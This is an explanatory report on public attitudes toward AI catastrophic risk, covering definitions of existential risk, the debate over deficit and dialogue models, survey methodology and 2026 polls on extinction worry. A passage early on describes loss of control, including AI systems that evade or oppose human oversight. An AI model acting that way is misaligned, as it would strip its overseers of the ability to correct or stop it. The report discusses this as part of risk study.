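# Public attitudes toward AI and catastrophic risk, and what dialogue with experts does to trust and policy support

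## What do "catastrophic risk", "trust" and "dialogue" mean here?

Public attitudes toward AI risk are the beliefs, worries and policy preferences that people outside the field hold about the harm AI might do. Researchers study them mainly through opinion surveys. Fewer studies examine whether questioning experts or deliberating with them changes people's opinions, increases their trust in the institutions involved, or increases their support for regulation.

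Before 2020 there were only a few academic surveys on the subject, and research remained scattered in the years that followed. For *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) used a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. They still saw a lack of good tracking studies, which repeat the same questions over time. In May 2023, AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computing, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.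 Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. By 2026 pollsters were routinely asking national samples about AI and its dangers.

The organisers meant the statement for the public as well as governments. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement should "open up discussion". In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, they said they hoped to move the topic further into the Overton window, the range of ideas people can raise in politics without seeming eccentric.

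### Catastrophe and extinction

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of vital systems, such as food supply or electricity. Existential risk is a type of catastrophic risk: the chance of human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. A poll question about a "threat to humanity" could refer to either.

The distinction comes from philosophy. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) sorts risks by scope (how many people and generations they reach) and severity (how badly they affect them). Existential risks are those whose harm is crushing and falls on all or nearly all future generations. A disaster that kills billions is not existential if the survivors rebuild. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone.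 Parfit thought the step from 99 to 100 per cent was a much greater loss than the step from peace to 99 per cent, because it wipes out all later history too. He also thought that most people would disagree with him. If he was right about them, a person can worry a great deal about an AI disaster without seeing extinction as a special case.

Bostrom's own category is wider than the one above because it includes futures in which humanity survives but stagnates permanently, or develops its full technological powers but uses them in irreparably bad ways. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction alone is a poor definition, since humanity will die out eventually, even if only when the universe can no longer support life. The concern is therefore premature extinction.

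AI might cause harm on this scale by two main routes. One is misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI systems that find weaknesses in software and write malicious code, and others that can supply information about biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds novices back. In April 2026 a group of scientists who meet as the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned that advances in tasks such as pathogen design are lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

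The other route is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates an active form, in which a system evades or opposes human oversight, from a passive one, in which people lose control by handing over too many important decisions, either under competitive pressure or because they trust the system. The *International AI Safety Report* argues that the active form requires a system that can undermine control, tends to use that ability, and has been deployed where it can do damage. Using evidence from before December 2025, the report judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, so its assessment may soon be out of date.

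*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares laws, reports and expert statements and finds no common definition of loss of control. Only some definitions require that nobody has a clear way to regain control. A permanent loss of control does not have to kill anyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists dystopia and the complete marginalisation of humanity among the possible results. Both are existential in the sense above, so a survey that asks only about extinction misses them. Experts also disagree about likelihood, from those who find loss of control implausible to those who take extinction seriously, so there is no single expert answer by which to judge the public right or wrong.

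### Worry, priority, policy and trust

Surveys about AI can measure at least four things, and mistaking one for another causes much confusion. Concern is how worried people say they are when a survey names a risk. Salience is how readily people think of the risk, and how high they rank it, when the question does not name it. Policy support is stated approval of a particular measure, such as mandatory safety standards or a slowdown. Institutional trust is the belief that a named body (a company, a government, a group of scientists) will act competently and in the public interest.

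Suppose a pollster asks a bus driver to name the country's biggest problems, and she says rent and hospital waiting times. Asked how worried she is that AI could cause a disaster, she says very worried. She supports a law that would make companies prove a system safe before release, but she thinks the agency in charge would be too weak to enforce it against them. Her answers are consistent, even though she scores high on concern and policy support and low on salience and trust.

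Part of her pattern shows up in real data. Dreksler and colleagues found general support for regulating AI in Europe and North America, alongside low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves and often limited trust in governments. They also stress that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it and from what they do. Most survey questions on AI measure what people think. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. That figure measures a belief and doesn't show how many of the 61 per cent lose sleep over it, would rank it above the cost of living, or want a particular law.

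What people trust matters as much as how much they trust it. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, the sociologist Brian Wynne (2006) argued that "science" covers so many practices that trust in it means almost nothing without further qualification. He added that people can accept a scientist's good intentions and still reasonably mistrust the arrangements she works under, such as when commercial interests come before the public's. Similarly, someone listening to an AI company's researcher may come to like and believe her without trusting her employer any more than before.

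### The deficit model and the turn to dialogue

Arguments about what experts achieve by talking to the public began long before AI, with nuclear power and then genetically modified (GM) crops. The deficit model holds that people object to a technology because they lack knowledge, and that teaching them the facts will change their minds. Wynne dates its first explicit statements to the 1970s, when opposition to nuclear power was growing and scientists began to contrast the "real" risk with the "perceived" risk that frightened the public. He finds the same assumption in a 1985 report on the public understanding of science by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. Nerlich (2017) reread that report and disagreed. She found that it did not yet discuss dialogue but did not denigrate the public either, and she looked for the model's origin in later social science.

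Wynne accepted that the public is ignorant of much science but denied that this explains its opposition to nuclear power or GM food. Experts counted deaths from a nuclear plant's routine emissions and found the risk smaller than that of driving a car. Opponents were worried about waste, uranium mining, weapons and civil liberties, none of which the calculation included, so understanding it perfectly would not have addressed their concerns. When more than 30 per cent of respondents in a European survey appeared to believe that only GM tomatoes contain genes, many scientists took this as the reason for public hostility to GM food. Wynne drew a different conclusion from fieldwork that used open questions. People expected surprises that no risk assessment could list, but they typically did not ask for a ban. They wanted institutions to admit the uncertainty, have an accountable plan for when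 things went wrong, and debate whose purposes the technology served. Such fieldwork is good at showing how people reason, but it is a poor way to measure how common that reasoning is.

UKRI's *science and society 20 years on* gives two British controversies, over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) and GM crops, as the background to political interest in dialogue. In 2000 a House of Lords committee reported on science and society, with Wynne as one of its two specialist advisers. When the UK Parliament (2001) debated the report, Lord Jenkin, who had chaired the inquiry, described a paradox: the public had a clear appetite for popular science, yet there was "a crisis of trust" in what scientists said. He argued that the one-way effort to improve public understanding had to give way to dialogue, which meant listening as well as informing.

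Old habits persisted after the vocabulary changed. In that same debate Lord Winston, chairman of the parent committee, argued that people's objections to science often lessen once somebody has explained the issues clearly. His evidence was that members received many letters protesting against stem-cell research before the vote and none afterwards, but people also stop writing when they have lost. Five years later, Wynne concluded that institutions kept renouncing the deficit model and then replacing it with new deficits: the public lacked trust, didn't understand that science deals in uncertainty, or didn't know the benefits.

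Peters defends one-way communication in *Beyond the deficit model*, objecting to treating dialogue as the "gold standard" and every plain transfer of knowledge as an insult to the audience. People do sometimes want to be told things. Critics of the deficit model weakened only the further assumption that telling people something leads them to agree.

### From message to mini-public

Trench, in *Towards an Analytical Framework of Science Communication Models*, doubts that science communication moved from deficit to dialogue as completely as its practitioners like to say. He distinguishes three models by who talks to whom. In the deficit model, experts transmit information to an audience. In dialogue, experts also hear back from the audience, sometimes only so that they can target their message better. In participation, members of the public talk to one another as well as to experts, and help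 set the agenda.

Applied to AI risk, this gives three rough levels of contact. The lowest is the message, such as a television warning, an open letter, or a paragraph of text in a survey experiment, which people cannot answer. The next is expert-public dialogue, in which members of the public put questions to experts and get replies, as at a public meeting. The highest is the mini-public, a small group chosen by lot to resemble the population, which learns about an issue and discusses it. A Deliberative Poll is a mini-public whose members fill in a survey before and after deliberating.

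Trench insists that his models form no hierarchy, and the ladder ranks the amount of contact, not merit. Each step up also changes several things. Members of a mini-public get access to experts, briefing material, time, and the company of strangers who hold different views, so we cannot simply attribute a change in their views to the experts.

Few AI studies are on the upper rungs. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023), a rapid review that the Ada Lovelace Institute published just before Britain's AI Safety Summit, drew on 14 representative surveys and nine deliberative processes. Much of that material concerned existing or near-term uses, such as health data, biometric identification and decisions on welfare benefits, and catastrophe was not its theme.

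### What people claim for dialogue

Advocates expect dialogue to change opinions, raise trust and build support for policy. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

The most modest of them is that opinions change. Winston expected objections to shrink. Field Reid and colleagues expect deliberation to yield informed and reasoned conclusions, a less specific prediction about which way opinions will move. They caution against assuming that people who know more about a technology will support it more. In a 2023 British survey, people with degrees who felt well informed were less likely than others to see benefits in facial recognition or targeted advertising. That is a correlation, and education brings much more than information, but it is enough to leave the direction of any change an open question. Bill Durodié raised a different objection in 2003. As Trench reports it, dialogue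 wrongly suggests that people can decide democratically whether a scientific finding is valid, and it may let policymakers escape responsibility for their decisions.

The Lords report and much of the British policy that followed were meant to restore trust. A 2004 government framework listed public confidence in science as an aim of engagement. Wynne, the main skeptic, argues that if people mistrust institutions because of how they behave, a conversation in which institutions examine everyone's assumptions except their own will not restore trust. *Twenty years after influential Lords report*, in Research Professional News, reports that Winston himself complained that people still do not trust scientists. This is only limited evidence that dialogue fails to build trust, because experts in the same article warned that the report's recommendations were still not being followed.

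AI differs most from the older cases in support for policy. The 2004 framework dealt with technologies that public scepticism might hold back, and dialogue was meant to help them proceed. Those who warn of AI catastrophe mostly want the public to support restraint. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. In the press release he recalled that the public was not paying attention to pandemics before COVID-19. This reasoning resembles the deficit model, except that it assumes people who haven't heard the facts are too calm rather than too sceptical. Wynne's objection still applies, because a person may have heard the warning and believe it, yet oppose a measure because she distrusts whoever would enforce it or cares more about something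 else. Field Reid and colleagues raised the second possibility about the 2023 summit, noting that policymakers' attention to issues such as national security may not reflect the main concerns of the public's many different groups.

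## How do researchers measure what the public thinks?

Almost every figure on public worry about AI comes from a multiple-choice survey answered on a screen. What the figure means depends on decisions the pollster made beforehand. Dreksler and colleagues sort these into two groups. The first covers whom to invite and how to survey them, and the second covers what to ask and how to word it. For example, in September 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults for Reuters and asked about AI's effect on society. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39 per cent called it negative, up from 36 per cent in August.

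### Whom a survey reaches

Ipsos runs its Reuters political polls on KnowledgePanel, a probability-based panel whose members it recruited by random selection, so each person had a known chance of being invited. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who usually answer surveys for small rewards. Random selection justifies a margin of error. With volunteers, nobody knows how likely a given person was to join, so the pollster has to assume that later adjustments remove any differences between volunteers and the public.

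A random panel still has to reach people who are rarely online, which matters when the subject is AI. Until 2024 Pew Research Center (2026) gave panel members without home internet a tablet and a data plan, and it now interviews some members by telephone. For a poll reported by Fox News (2026), pollsters drew 1,001 people at random from a national list of registered voters, then reached them by landline, mobile phone or text message. That method leaves out adults who are not registered to vote.

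Neither the pollster's name nor the word "representative" reliably shows how a sample was recruited. Ipsos also owns an opt-in panel, which Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch used in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) to survey 9,000 people in nine countries about military AI. They set quotas for gender, age and region and aimed to represent internet users, not all adults. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) calls its sample of 2,519 people from a commercial web panel "representative".

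After the interviews, researchers weight the answers, counting some more than others so that the sample resembles the population. If graduates make up half of a sample but only 40 per cent of adults, each graduate's answer counts 0.8 times and everyone else's 1.2 times. If 30 per cent of graduates and 40 per cent of non-graduates call AI's effect negative, the raw figure is 35 per cent and the weighted figure is 36 per cent. For the May round of the Reuters poll, Ipsos (2026) weighted by gender, age, race, region, urban or rural residence, education, income, 2024 vote and party.

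Weighting corrects only for the characteristics on the list, and that list does not include AI use, even though AI use could affect the results. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 members of a probability panel, 54 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the United States over the next ten years to be negative, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. Non-users made up 21 per cent of the weighted sample. If they had made up only 10 per cent, with everyone else in the same proportions, the national share expecting a negative effect would have been near 37 per cent instead of 39.

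For a percentage p from n people, the 95 per cent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(d × p(1 − p) / n)

Pollsters normally quote the margin of error for p = 50 per cent, where it is widest. The d is the design effect, which measures how much precision is lost to unequal weights. Ipsos's design effect in May was 1.07, so its 1,271 respondents gave a margin of 2.8 points. AP-NORC (2025), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 1,289 people and had a margin of 3.8 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.9. At Annenberg's design effect of 1.67, 1,320 respondents give the same precision as about 790 equally weighted ones. A high design effect means that the number of interviews overstates a poll's precision, but it does not make the poll bad, since heavy weighting may have corrected a real imbalance in the sample.

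A poll's margin of error covers only chance differences between the sample and the public. It leaves out errors that arise when people refuse to take part, misread the question, or don't pay attention.

### Careless, bogus and machine-made answers

Opt-in panels pay members per survey, which gives them a reason to rush. Jungherr and colleagues report that Ipsos removed a total of 1,388 "speeders", who finished in less than a third of the median time, and "straightliners", who gave the same answer all the way down a grid. Another 241 people failed two of three attention checks. If the 9,000 are those who remained, about 15 per cent of the people who completed the questionnaire were removed.

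Even a few careless respondents can greatly inflate the measured share of people who hold a rare opinion, though they barely change the figure for a common one. Suppose 2 per cent of the public would welcome AI replacing humanity, and 5 per cent of respondents tick yes or no at random. The survey will show 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 50 = 4.4 per cent in favour, and more than half of those yes answers will be random. If 39 per cent would say yes, the same random answering moves the result by only about half a point. A bigger sample does not help, because the number of random answers grows with it. Anyone reporting that a small minority holds an extreme view about AI therefore needs to show how they excluded bogus answers.

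Language models make the problem harder. The panel that Jungherr and colleagues used checks for automated sign-ups, duplicate entries and disguised internet connections, but those checks do little against a genuine member who pastes the questions into a chatbot. A chatbot can also pass attention checks that a bored human would fail. Its answers may not be random, and if they lean toward moderate replies, extreme opinions will look rarer than they are and the arithmetic above will no longer give even the direction of the error. Random recruitment protects partly against false responses, because people can't join a probability panel under several names to collect more rewards, but an invited member can still use a chatbot.

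### Three points in a month

The Reuters figures rose from 36 to 39 per cent, and the published margin of error was 3 points. It is tempting to compare the two numbers and call the rise borderline. But both months carry error, and for two separate samples the errors combine:

margin of the difference = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The margin of error for the difference between 39% and 36% is about 3.8 points either way before weighting, assuming 1,277 people in each poll. The August sample was probably slightly smaller, since Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,215 people for its Reuters political poll of 21–24 August. Using that number and May's design effect widens the margin to 3.9 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. If opinion had not changed, chance would still produce a gap this large, in either direction,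 about one time in seven. The shares are also rounded, so the unrounded gap could be anywhere from two to four points. Ipsos would have needed to interview around 2,100 people each month for a three-point change to exceed the margin.

Opinion may still have changed, and a rise remains more likely than a fall. The Straits Times reported that 39 per cent was the highest share since pollsters began asking the question in March. The share was 35 per cent in May, and the four-point rise since then is almost exactly equal to the margin of error for that change. This is slightly better evidence of a trend, but anyone who compares enough pairs of months will eventually find a difference that exceeds the margin by chance.

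Gallup (2026) found that 39 per cent of Americans said AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent in 2025. Annenberg surveyed the same people twice, and 1,241 of them answered in both spring and summer. This measures change more precisely, because lasting differences between people cancel out. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12 points, and comparing each person with their own earlier answer cut the margin of error on that change from about 4.8 points to 3.6. The share expecting AI to affect the country negatively fell by 2 points, well within the margin of error. Annenberg's fieldwork ended in July, so it cannot rule out a shift in September. Overall, there is better evidence that opinion of AI worsened over the year than that it worsened suddenly in one month.

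Even if the rise were certain, it would not show that more people fear catastrophe. In May the question was about the impact AI "is having on society today", so someone might answer "negative" because of deepfakes, lost jobs or a nearby data centre.

### The answers on offer

In September, 11 per cent of respondents called AI's effect positive, and half chose neither positive nor negative. The Straits Times wrote that this half "were not sure or did not answer the question", which looks like a mistake. In May, Ipsos offered five answers, from "very positive" to "very negative", with "mix of positive and negative" in the middle and no "not sure" option. The mix drew 54 per cent, and 2 per cent skipped the question. If Ipsos kept those options in September, the newspaper reported a mixed view held by about half of respondents as uncertainty or no answer.

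Removing the middle option changes the results a great deal. In October 2026 ABC News and the Washington Post also commissioned a poll on KnowledgePanel. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57 per cent said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good, apparently with no option in between. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offered both "about equal" and "don't know", and nearly two-fifths of respondents chose one of these.

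| Poll and question | Positive (%) | Middle (%) | Negative (%) | Not sure or no answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos for Reuters, May 2026: effect on society today | 10 | 54 | 35 | 2 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026: effect on the US over ten years | 18 | 35 | 39 | 8 |
| YouGov, August 2025: benefits against drawbacks for society | 25 | 20 | 36 | 19 |
| ABC News/Washington Post, October 2026, from The Pulse of NH: good or bad for society | 42 | none | 57 | 1 |

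An editor could accurately report "majority says AI is bad" from the last row or "only one in three is negative" from the first. The positive share rises even more than the negative share when the scale has no middle, so people in the middle are not simply pessimists who hold back their view. The questions also differ in wording and date, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to the answer scale, but no plausible change in mood between September and October would raise the positive share from 11 to 42 per cent.

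The share of people who answer "don't know" also depends on how a question is asked. In the spring Annenberg survey, 1 per cent were unsure whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI, while 33 per cent were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Such a large gap more likely arose because only the second question showed "not sure" as a choice than because people found it harder. The share also depends on how pollsters code the answers. Pew reports "not sure" answers separately when it offers that choice. When it doesn't, it counts telephone respondents who say "I don't know" under "no answer", along with those who refuse.

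A fall in the share of people answering "don't know" can also look like a change of mind. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in April 2025 and March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in education. "More harm" rose from 54 to 64 per cent, but "more good" fell by only 5 points. The other 5 points came from a drop in the share giving no opinion. Among those who gave an opinion, the share answering "more harm" rose from 63 to 70 per cent.

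### Agreement, premises and order

The 61 per cent that the Center for AI Safety cited beside its extinction statement appears to be the share of respondents who agreed that AI poses risks to humanity in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023. i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk* reported that another 22 per cent disagreed. The answers included "strongly agree", so respondents seem to have judged a single statement instead of choosing between two. That format is prone to agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever they read, out of politeness or haste. If a tenth of respondents agreed for that reason, the share among the rest would be 51 out of 90, or 57 per cent. That is still a majority, though the same correction might erase a narrower one. Pollsters can check for this bias by giving half the sample the opposite statement, that AI poses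 no risk to humanity. If many people in both halves agree, the format is producing part of the result.

Small words matter a lot in such statements. The British version of one item in Jungherr and colleagues' survey reads "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity." People can agree with that and still think disaster very unlikely, because of the "could", or expect governments to step in, because of the "unchecked". In the stronger German original, uncontrolled development *will* be an existential threat. On a scale from 1 to 7, Germans averaged 5.03 and Britons 5.60. The item on jobs has the same mismatch, with "will" in German and "is likely to" in English, and a gap of 0.87. The gaps are only 0.17 and 0.29 on the two risk items that make equally strong claims in both languages. Four items are too few to settle the matter, but translation may explain part of the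 apparent British pessimism.

A question with a leading premise goes further by giving respondents a reason to hold a view before asking what they think. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) told 1,087 adults that an AI executive had said AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs", then asked how this made them feel. Forty-eight per cent expressed fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers. This figure measures reactions to the warning, so it would be wrong to report it as the share who already feared for their jobs.

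The same survey shows how hard it is to interpret a difference between two loaded questions. Respondents were sceptical when asked about AI in war, but more favourable when asked about the US military using it to find targets in Iran. Slingshot attributes the difference to the first question being abstract and the second specific. But the first question opened with Anthropic refusing to let the military use its model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, while the second opened with the military's claim to have identified over 2,000 targets at a pace impossible without AI. Respondents therefore read about an objection before answering the first question and an achievement before answering the second, which alone could explain the difference.

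Earlier questions can act as premises too. Slingshot's last published question quotes Elon Musk calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and asks whether people trust him to manage it. If respondents heard the questions in the published order, they had already learned that his company's chatbot had produced sexualised images of children. Most did not trust him, but the survey cannot show how many already distrusted him before taking it.

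Pollsters can spread the effects of answer order across the options by varying that order. When Pew Research Center (2026) asks how the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel, it randomly swaps the first two options and keeps the third last, so any advantage from being listed first falls equally on the two it swaps. Varying the order of answers does not correct for the influence of earlier questions.

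### Answers made up on the spot

All these effects are stronger when people have no settled view to report. A non-attitude is an answer that a respondent invents when asked, and non-attitudes are likely on AI policy. In May 2026 Ipsos asked which party had the better approach to various issues, and 54 per cent answered "don't know" on AI, compared with 27 per cent on the economy and 22 per cent on immigration. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled a list of issues better than Donald Trump, and 24 per cent answered "about the same" on AI regulation, more than on any other issue. Some of those people may have judged that both politicians would do little about AI, which is a real opinion. Others probably had no view and found "about the same" easier than saying so.

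Asking the same people twice gives a better test. The two sets of answers would correlate at 1 if everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and near 0 if everyone guessed. Annenberg asked people twice, about four months apart, what effect they expected AI to have on the country, and found a correlation of 0.64. That figure leaves out about 150 of the 1,241 people interviewed twice. Most of those left out presumably said "not sure" at least once, so the figure covers the people readiest to give an opinion. A question about behaviour, how often people had used AI in the past month, had a similar correlation of 0.66.

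So expectations about AI are partly stable. Researchers cannot tell from two interviews how much of the change came from people who changed their minds and how much from people who never had a view and were guessing. A third interview would help because real changes tend to accumulate, so the first and third answers should resemble each other less than consecutive answers do. Guesses would be equally unrelated however far apart the interviews are.

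Letting people decline to answer leaves gaps in the data. In Britain, only 677 of Jungherr and colleagues' 1,000 respondents answered all four questions about AI's benefits, and 783 answered all four about its risks. The researchers filled the gaps by multiple imputation, which predicts each missing answer from the person's other answers. They repeated this 20 times so that the results would reflect how much the predictions varied. This method keeps people who are unsure in the analysis, but it also assigns opinions to some who said they had none.

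### Who pays for the poll

Groups that campaign on AI risk and companies that sell AI both commission polls, and readers reasonably suspect both. To test a sponsor's influence fairly, researchers would need to ask identical questions, in the same order, of samples from the same panel in the same week. Comparing an advocacy group's headline result with a university's does not meet that standard. The Reuters and ABC polls were from two news organisations and used the same panel, yet their shares of negative answers differ by 18 points. If an advocacy group had published the 57 per cent figure, many people would have blamed the sponsor.

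Sponsors can get a result they like without interfering with the sample, and many buy their samples from the same suppliers as everyone else. For example, Ipsos (2026) used KnowledgePanel for a survey on AI at work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. When two surveys use the same wording and the same panel, a sponsor has few other ways to influence the results, unless respondents learn who is paying and adjust their answers.

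Sponsors influence a poll mainly by choosing the questions, the premises and which results to publish. Ipsos (2025) introduced the results of its 21-country survey for Google as "some of the findings". News organisations also choose what to publish, and Ipsos marked several questions in the May Reuters poll "held for future release". Dreksler and colleagues add that surveys from outside universities often engage little with the theory of attitudes, and that too few surveys, academic or not, use validated measures. The full questionnaire, in order and with every result, is a better guide to a poll's quality than the sponsor's name.

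### More than one question

Validated measures are usually scales, which ask about the same attitude several ways and average the answers. Jungherr and colleagues use one four-item scale for AI's risks (unemployment, loss of control over our lives, manipulation of voters, existential threats) and another for its benefits (economic growth, government planning, parties' communication with voters, help against existential threats). Odd wording in one item then affects only a quarter of the score. Because the scales are separate, a person can also score high on both, which would not show up in the answer to a question about whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

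How well the items hang together has a standard measure, Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation r it is roughly

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.92 for five items on whether AI will be good or bad for jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life. That implies an average correlation of about 0.7 between items, so a score combining all five is much more reliable than any single item. But respondents who choose the same number for every item also raise alpha, so a high value doesn't prove that people thought about each one.

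Scales are also open to agreement bias unless some items are reverse-worded. Jungherr and colleagues used two AI scales, one for risks and one for benefits, and neither has reverse-worded items. They were surprised to find that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, and they suggest that some may regard military AI as a strategic necessity. A tendency to mark the high end of every scale would also push the result in that direction. Their model includes the benefits scale, which should control for some of that tendency, though perhaps not all of it.

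Other researchers ask about many possible futures. For *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), respondents in Germany and China each rated a random 15 of 71 short scenarios, from AI creating jobs to AI perceiving humans as a threat. They judged how likely each was within ten years, how risky, how useful, and how good or bad overall. Averaging each person's ratings shows who is generally wary, while averaging the ratings of each scenario shows which futures worry people most. These two results are easy to confuse. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.52 between risk and benefit across 71 topics. Topics that people find riskier tend to be ones they find less useful, but this does not show that people who see great risk in AI see little benefit.

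Researchers need an experiment to measure how a question's wording affects answers. In a split-sample design, a computer randomly gives half the respondents one version of a question and half another. Random assignment makes the halves alike, so a difference in answers beyond the margin of error comes from the wording. The results are less precise because each version goes to only half the sample. In an April 2026 poll of 2,560 people for ABC News and the Washington Post, Ipsos (2026) put the margin of error at 2 points for the full sample and 2.8 points for questions that went to half of it. The margin for the difference between two such halves is about 4 points, so even a large national poll can miss a modest wording effect.

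A conjoint experiment varies several things at once. Respondents choose between two hypothetical packages, such as two sets of AI rules that differ at random in who licenses new systems, how heavy the fines are and how long the rules delay new products. The analyst takes the share of packages people chose when the delay was one year and subtracts the share when it was five. Because the other features also vary at random, the difference is the average effect of the delay across them. A single question can establish that people like safety rules, while a conjoint can estimate how much delay they would accept for stricter ones. However, a small average effect may mean that everyone cares slightly, or that two groups care strongly in opposite directions. The choices are also hypothetical, so respondents don't have to live with the rules they pick.

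Recording people's spoken answers can reveal their reasons, but it measures opinion less precisely. Slingshot had people answer into a microphone, then transcribed and sorted what they said. When asked how they felt about AI in general, 33 per cent fell into a group that Slingshot labelled "concerned but mixed", and a few said without prompting that even AI's builders do not seem to be in control of it. When asked about six AI companies by name, most people had little to say because they did not know enough to tell the companies apart. A favourable-to-unfavourable scale would have recorded an opinion from many of them anyway. The percentages deserve less weight than the remarks because they depend on how Slingshot drew its categories, Slingshot does not explain in its write-up how it recruited or weighted respondents, and people willing to talk into a microphone about AI may differ from those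 who aren't.

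## How many people worry about an AI catastrophe, who are they, and has the number grown?

When pollsters asked Americans in 2026 about the possibility of AI wiping out humanity, between 27 and 38 per cent called it likely, called the risk high, or said they were very concerned. Adding the milder answers brings the total to 63 per cent in one poll and 73 per cent in another. It is harder to say whether more people worry now than in 2023, because few pollsters have asked about extinction twice in the same words.

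### The 2026 figures

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports the highest total of people who were very or somewhat concerned. Thirty-eight per cent of American adults were very concerned, and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Fourteen per cent were not so concerned and 11 per cent not concerned at all.

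Two weeks earlier, from 13 to 15 September, the London firm Public First had surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news outlet Politico, asking how great the risk was. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent saw a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15 per cent or so presumably did not know.

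Two other polls produced lower figures. In the ABC News and Washington Post poll of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI (The Pulse of NH). The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters before the summer, and 27 per cent thought extinction from AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

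| Poll | Date in 2026 | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, from Jain | 29 May–3 June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, from The Blaze | 13–15 September | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
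| ABC News/Washington Post, from The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October | How great the risk of human extinction is from AI's growth | 33% high |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3 per cent could give a different impression in each of these polls. She could tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, because a 3 per cent chance of everyone dying is alarming. She might tell Politico that the risk is moderate, and she would tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially" also covers very small risks.

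Much of the spread therefore depends on which answers we count. If we count only Politico's top two answers, its total drops from 63 to 37 per cent, close to ABC's 33 per cent and to the 38 per cent who were very concerned in Quinnipiac's poll. I would not give this agreement too much weight, since Quinnipiac's figure measures concern and the other two are estimates of risk.

Answers about extinction may also depend on which other risks a poll covers. ABC's respondents rated several less severe dangers too, and 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent of many jobs disappearing, and 62 per cent of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. The smallest share saw a high risk of extinction, which may seem more remote next to hacking than when a pollster asks about it alone.

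Accounts of Politico's 17 per cent differ. Landymore describes these people as almost certain that AI *could* wipe out humanity, a far weaker belief than that it *will*. The Blaze and Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* both describe them as expecting it to happen, which fits better with a scale that runs down through "significant" and "moderate" risk. Careless answers can't explain much of the figure. If 5 per cent of respondents had picked one of five answers at random, they would have added only one point to it. But the accounts of the poll mention no deadline, so someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity in 500 years would be counted with someone who expects it by 2035.

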